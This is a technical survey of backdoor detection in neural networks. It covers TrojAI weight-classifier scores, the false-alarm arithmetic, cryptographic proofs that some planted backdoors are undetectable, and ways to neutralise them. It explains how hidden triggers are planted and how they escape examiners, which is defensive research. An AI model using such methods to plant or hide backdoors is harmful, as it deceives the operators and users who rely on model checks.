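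Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested whether the backdoored models in a set of image classifiers had larger weights, as one might expect because a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weights separated clean from backdoored models no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. The weights did carry some evidence of the backdoor, but nobody could say in advance where it would be.

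Huster and colleagues therefore let the data decide, training a separate detector for each architecture.

1. The program collects clean and backdoored models that share an architecture.
2. If all of them started from the same public model, it subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what later training changed. It also rescales each layer to a common spread.
3. It finds the 25 weight arrays that best separate the two groups, and within them the 1,000 individual weights that do so best.
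4. It fits a formula that turns these weights x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ into a probability that the model has a backdoor:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁x₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀))

The constants b and c come from the training examples. To check a new model, the program only has to read 1,000 numbers and evaluate the formula.

TrojAI scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The comparison without the public base model matters most to a checker who has only the suspect file.

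| TrojAI round and task | Training models | AUC with base model subtracted | AUC without it | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, recognizing images | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, finding objects in images | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, acting in a simulated world | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
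| 16, acting in a simulated world | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Another TrojAI team fed summary statistics of each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and norms, to standard classifiers. Reese and colleagues report that this method reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 in round 13 and 0.72 in one of three rounds on malware detectors. It took about ten minutes to process all the models in a typical malware round.

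At a low false alarm rate, a detector's hit rate can be well below its AUC. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms catches about 75% of the backdoored models. With an AUC of 0.75, it catches about 25%. Catching 95% at the same false alarm rate requires an AUC of 0.99, which few of these detectors reached.

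### What lowers the scores in practice

Round 13 of TrojAI is the strongest reason not to trust a high score. The test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models, and the linear classifier did no better than guessing. The competing detector that scored 0.93 used trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. Detectors from early rounds also tended to do much worse on models from other rounds, even when the task was the same.

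An unfamiliar architecture is even harder to check, because the positions of the 1,000 chosen weights mean nothing in a network with a different layout. The checker has to train a new detector, and Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 example models for that. In a round with nine combinations of task and architecture, they had only about 23 models for each, and many of the detectors did poorly. Adding models from the test set raised the average AUC to 0.77. Training 50 large language models would take far more compute than training 50 small image classifiers.

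Even in models with the same layout, a given position may not have a fixed meaning, because networks trained from different random starting points can hold equivalent neurons in a different order. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the values in each array before comparing them. On models from a 2022 competition, which had random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognize traffic signs. However, a sorted list, like a histogram, doesn't show whether values have been rearranged. Sorting also gave worse results on some models that shared a starting point, where the positions had been informative.

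Larger networks are also harder to check. When a network has far more weights than its task requires, a backdoor can be spread thinly over many of them, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex architectures. TrojAI covered language models in its last rounds, but not those with more than 7 billion weights.

The language-model results also depended on how reliable the backdoors were. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on models whose triggers worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four detectors dropped to about the level of guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. These tests were not limited to weight inspection and included detectors that run the model.

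Publishers often change a language model by training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which stay unchanged. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) tests a detector on models that learned a hidden payload this way. The detector trains small probes on the values inside the network's layers and compares the results with those from the same model without the adapter. Its threshold allows a 5% false alarm rate. A linear probe missed the altered Qwen3 14B and a small neural-network probe missed the altered Llama 3.1 8B, but together they caught every model in the first set of tests. Flagging a model when either probe raises an alarm can as much as double the false alarm rate. The method also requires the original model and the ability to run both models, so someone who has only the altered model's weights can't use it.

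A tamperer who has a copy of the detector can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Reese and colleagues list such evasion among the main weaknesses of weight analysis. The 2022 competition used backdoors designed to evade detection, and the sorted classifier still scored between 0.87 and 1.0 on them. But the classifier had been trained on other backdoors of the same kind, and the competition's backdoors were not designed to fool it specifically.

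TrojAI's own test team made the backdoored models, so the scores measure how well detectors recognize that team's work. Labeled samples from criminals and intelligence services aren't available, and their methods may leave different traces. Some clean models learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and the resulting weaknesses can look like deliberate backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and report that they often led to false alarms. Quantization and pruning can also alter the weights in ways that imitate or mask a backdoor, which makes converted models harder to check.

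### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector that keeps its test scores in the field will mostly raise false alarms if few models are bad. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. A repository runs it on 100,000 models, of which 100 are bad. The detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

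95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The same detector looks far better in a competition where half the models are bad.

| Share of models that are bad | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |

The detector is still informative, since an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.9% and a pass lowers it to about 0.005%. But a repository that deleted every flagged model would remove more than 50 clean models for each backdoored one. A weight classifier can't determine for certain whether a model has a backdoor, because it returns only a probability and doesn't identify the trigger.

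One TrojAI team suggests screening models quickly with weight analysis, then running trigger inversion, which takes much more computation, on those it flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 27% of the models that failed both would be bad. The gain may be smaller, because a clean model with a natural trojan could fail both tests.

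Lowering the false alarm rate helps more, but a low rate is hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest training set in the table of TrojAI rounds has 288 models, clean and backdoored combined.

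## What has been proved about undetectable changes

The TrojAI detectors caught many backdoors but missed others, and cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, no practical detector can catch them all. Someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that escapes any test a computer could finish in a reasonable time, even a test that reads every weight. The proofs assume that certain computations are hard, and each covers only certain models.

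### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game.

1. A referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee produces an altered one.
2. The referee gives the model to an examiner, who knows the method of alteration but not the secret key that activates the backdoor.
3. The examiner says whether the model is honest or altered.

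An examiner who guesses is right half the time. The examiner's advantage measures any improvement on that:

advantage = |2 × P(right) − 1| = |hit rate − false alarm rate|

An examiner who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if every examiner's advantage shrinks toward zero as the network grows. Such a proof establishes little about a network of any particular size, just as the difficulty of factoring large numbers doesn't make 15 hard to factor.

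Honest training uses random numbers, so it gives different weights each time and the examiner has no single correct model to compare with. To escape detection, the altered models as a group only have to look like the honest models as a group.

The result depends on whether the examiner has black-box or white-box access. An examiner with black-box access can choose inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of a remote service. An examiner with white-box access can also see every weight.

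Whether a change is undetectable can also depend on the examiner's computing power. Under computational undetectability, no efficient examiner can tell altered models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing, though an examiner with unlimited time could try every possible key. Under statistical undetectability, honest training and the altered version produce almost the same distribution of models, so even an examiner with unlimited time can do little better than guess. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any examiner can have, where advantage is the difference between the rates at which the examiner flags altered and honest models. If the distance is 0.02 and both kinds of model are equally likely, the best possible examiner is right 51% of the time.

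### Any classifier, if the examiner can only ask questions

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that an examiner who can only query the model cannot detect. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures, including those on model files, need the same assumption.

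The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. Nobody can produce one without the key, and no computer can find one by trial and error.

Even someone who reads all the weights cannot find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, and seeing other people's activated inputs doesn't help. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so this theorem does not rule out that someone who reads all the weights could detect the backdoor.

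### Random one-layer networks, if the examiner sees everything

Their full-view theorem covers a much narrower class, networks trained with random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. If certain lattice problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, then an efficient examiner cannot detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a similar result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer.

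The malicious trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could therefore receive proof that the provider ran the right program on the right data and still get a backdoored model.

The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about a classifier. Suppose a training method produces classifiers whose answers cannot be altered by any small change to an input. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in these classifiers, an examiner cannot tell an original classifier from a backdoored one in which a small change to any input can alter the answer.

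This backdoor has two weaknesses. Activating it means adding the same secret vector, the key, to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), people without the key can also efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

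In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built a working version with ordinary scientific software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). The altered model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Using the secret key changed 86.9% of the answers at first, and more than 99% after the researchers adjusted one setting.

A random key also changed 48.9% of the answers, which supports the objection that the secret key adds little power. If each random key independently has a 48.9% chance of changing a given answer, at least one of five random keys would change it about 97% of the time.

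Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, found no significant difference between the altered and clean models. This is weak evidence that the change is undetectable. The tests also found no difference between two clean models, which shows that they don't readily raise false alarms but doesn't show that they could catch a backdoor. The networks had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues say that nothing shows that the underlying problem is hard at that size. The experiment also didn't include an examiner who adapts each query to earlier answers. It does show that planting such a backdoor requires no special cryptographic software.

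### Wider classes, if everyone obfuscates

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended full-view undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the publisher obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. People who see this backdoor in use also can't learn its key.

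The theorem requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a tool that rewrites programs. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build this tool, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

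The honest models in the game must be obfuscated too, because otherwise the examiner could flag every obfuscated network. The theorem therefore does not cover the ordinary weight files that people download today. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the method to language models, under a further assumption about hiding messages in text.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved a theorem about models closer to those people download. It covers pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The backdoor changes only those layers.

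The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called Sparse PCA. The examiner receives t lists of d random numbers and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The lists on the left are plain noise. Those on the right vary slightly more along a secret direction v, which involves only k of the d numbers. The extra variance is θ. With d = 512 and k = 22, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose the 22 positions. Researchers believe no efficient method can solve the problem if θ is far below k√(log d / t).

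A pretrained model is one fixed set of weights, so the game has no natural group of honest models. Choudhary and colleagues create such a group by adding random noise to the clean weights. They prove that no efficient examiner can tell the backdoored model from a clean model with this noise added. The noise-added models gave the same answer as the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images.

Choudhary and colleagues reason that a model's answers determine whether it has a backdoor. A sound detector must therefore pass the noise-added model, and it must also pass the backdoored one because it can't tell the two apart. An operator doesn't have to accept this standard, because publishers seldom have a reason to add noise to a finished model and flagging both kinds would do little harm. The theorem does not rule out a test that separates backdoored models from ordinary published ones.

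The experiments covered three architectures and three sets of small images. Three existing trigger-reconstruction detectors each examined ten backdoored and ten noise-added models per combination. Their mean advantage was 0.12. Even a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16 with so few models, because the measure ignores which group it flagged more often. One detector, UNICORN, reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations. In one of them, vision transformers trained on traffic signs, it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the noise-added ones. With 27 comparisons, one or two advantages that large could be luck.

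Measuring accuracy might have worked better. The paper's summary gives the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8 percentage points, but the detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points. ResNet-18's accuracy on house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. A test with 1,000 labeled images has a sampling error of about one point, so it would usually reveal a drop that large. It would be much less useful for the vision transformers, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

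An accuracy test is an efficient way to examine a model, so if the theorem's guarantee held for the tested models, the backdoored and noise-added ones would have scored about the same. Some did not, apparently because the signal strength θ was too large. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, θ should be far below k√(log d / t), which is about 17, but the values used were at least 419 times k, or about 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ did not grow faster than k from one architecture to another, which they consider compatible with a theorem about ever larger networks. But that does not show that the guarantee holds for the networks they tested.

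An examiner with the original weights could have seen the change directly. Noise alone moves a column of 512 weights by a squared distance of about 512, in units of the noise variance. A signal with θ = 9,200 adds 9,200 on average, making the total about 19 times as large.

### Deep networks with a frozen random first layer

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability, which holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. Their result applies to deep networks that meet three conditions.

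- The first layer reduces n inputs to m outputs with random, normally distributed weights that training never changes.
- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the total variation distance between honest and altered models is then at most of order √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is small only if the layer has far more inputs than outputs. For √(m/n) to be 0.01, the layer needs 10,000 inputs for every output.

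This backdoor lets the key holder change an input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, which could fool a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match. It doesn't let the key holder choose a wrong answer for the model to give. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find any pair of substantially different inputs with almost the same output. An honest developer could use the same property to prove that they trained a model.

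Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test whose advantage is close to the best possible. The examiner adds up the squares of the first layer's weights. The sum averages mn in an unaltered layer, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), and about m less in an altered one.

Their demonstration used small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. An honest layer's sum of squares averages 200,704, with a standard deviation of 634, and the backdoor lowers the average by about 256. If both sums follow normal curves, a test based on the sum has an advantage of about 0.16 and is right 58% of the time. The theorem gives only a weak guarantee at this size, because √(m/n) is 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave measuring the actual distance to future work.

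Separate tests on single layers used much stronger backdoors. The secret input gave an output of less than 10⁻⁹, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. At that strength, unaltered and altered layers are no longer statistically close. Efficient tests may still fail to tell them apart, but nobody has proved this.

Most networks in use don't meet the conditions. An ordinary classifier narrows to a few outputs at the end, which violates the second condition. Language models normally train their first layer instead of leaving it random.

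### Why a trusted copy still works

Despite these theorems, an operator who has the hash of a trusted copy can still detect tampering, because planting any of these backdoors in that file would change its hash. The operator only has to check whether the file is the same, whereas the examiner in the game has to tell two groups of models apart.

The theorems matter when an untrusted party trained or altered the model before anyone recorded a hash. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the classifier may have a backdoor.

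The theorems prove that someone can design certain changes to escape detection, not that ordinary tampering escapes it. Zeroing the critical weight in Llama-7B, for example, is obvious from a few of the model's answers. A Rowhammer attacker who can flip only a handful of bits has far less freedom than a trainer who chooses a whole layer's random numbers. Scanning can still catch careless or poorly equipped tamperers, but a model that passes may have a backdoor.

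### Neutralizing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making backdoors harmless without first detecting them. Choudhary and colleagues agree and cite theoretical work from 2025 on removing backdoors in this way.

One option is verified training, in which the provider proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Verified training suits a customer who knows exactly how to train the model and only needs computing power. It is much harder to apply when the provider also chooses the method.

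Training the model a little more on clean data can also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that standard training leaves unchanged, whatever the training goal. A customer would probably notice that training had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues tested how further training affects their own backdoors. They retrained the fully connected layers on about 400 to 700 clean images, going through the images 20 times. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after retraining.

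| Network | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The method nearly removed the backdoor in two combinations and had almost no effect in three. Improved accuracy did not reliably show that the backdoor was gone. The small convolutional network's accuracy on photographs rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the original 80.2%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. Longer training or retraining more of the network might work better, but this experiment tested neither.

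A third option, input smoothing, leaves the weights unchanged. The operator makes several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. Suppose the input is a single number, the output lies between 0 and 1, and a trigger raises the input by 1. If the operator averages over all inputs within 10 of the one received, the ranges with and without the trigger are each 20 units long and overlap by 19. The trigger can then change the average by at most 1/20, however the model behaves.

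Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general version of this for triggers much smaller than the noise. Their method works on any model, including one designed by an adversary, and takes only a fixed number of runs per input. More noise stops larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. The operator therefore needs some idea of how large the trigger could be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on their implementation.

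Smoothing would not help against the backdoor in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem. That backdoor makes two different inputs give nearly the same output, even after the operator adds the same noise to both, so their averaged outputs are also nearly equal.

Operators can also look for signs that someone is using a backdoor. Collins and colleagues point out that their backdoor adds the same vector to every input it affects, so the vector might show up as a repeated pattern in a log of inputs, even though the weights look clean. They have not tested this.
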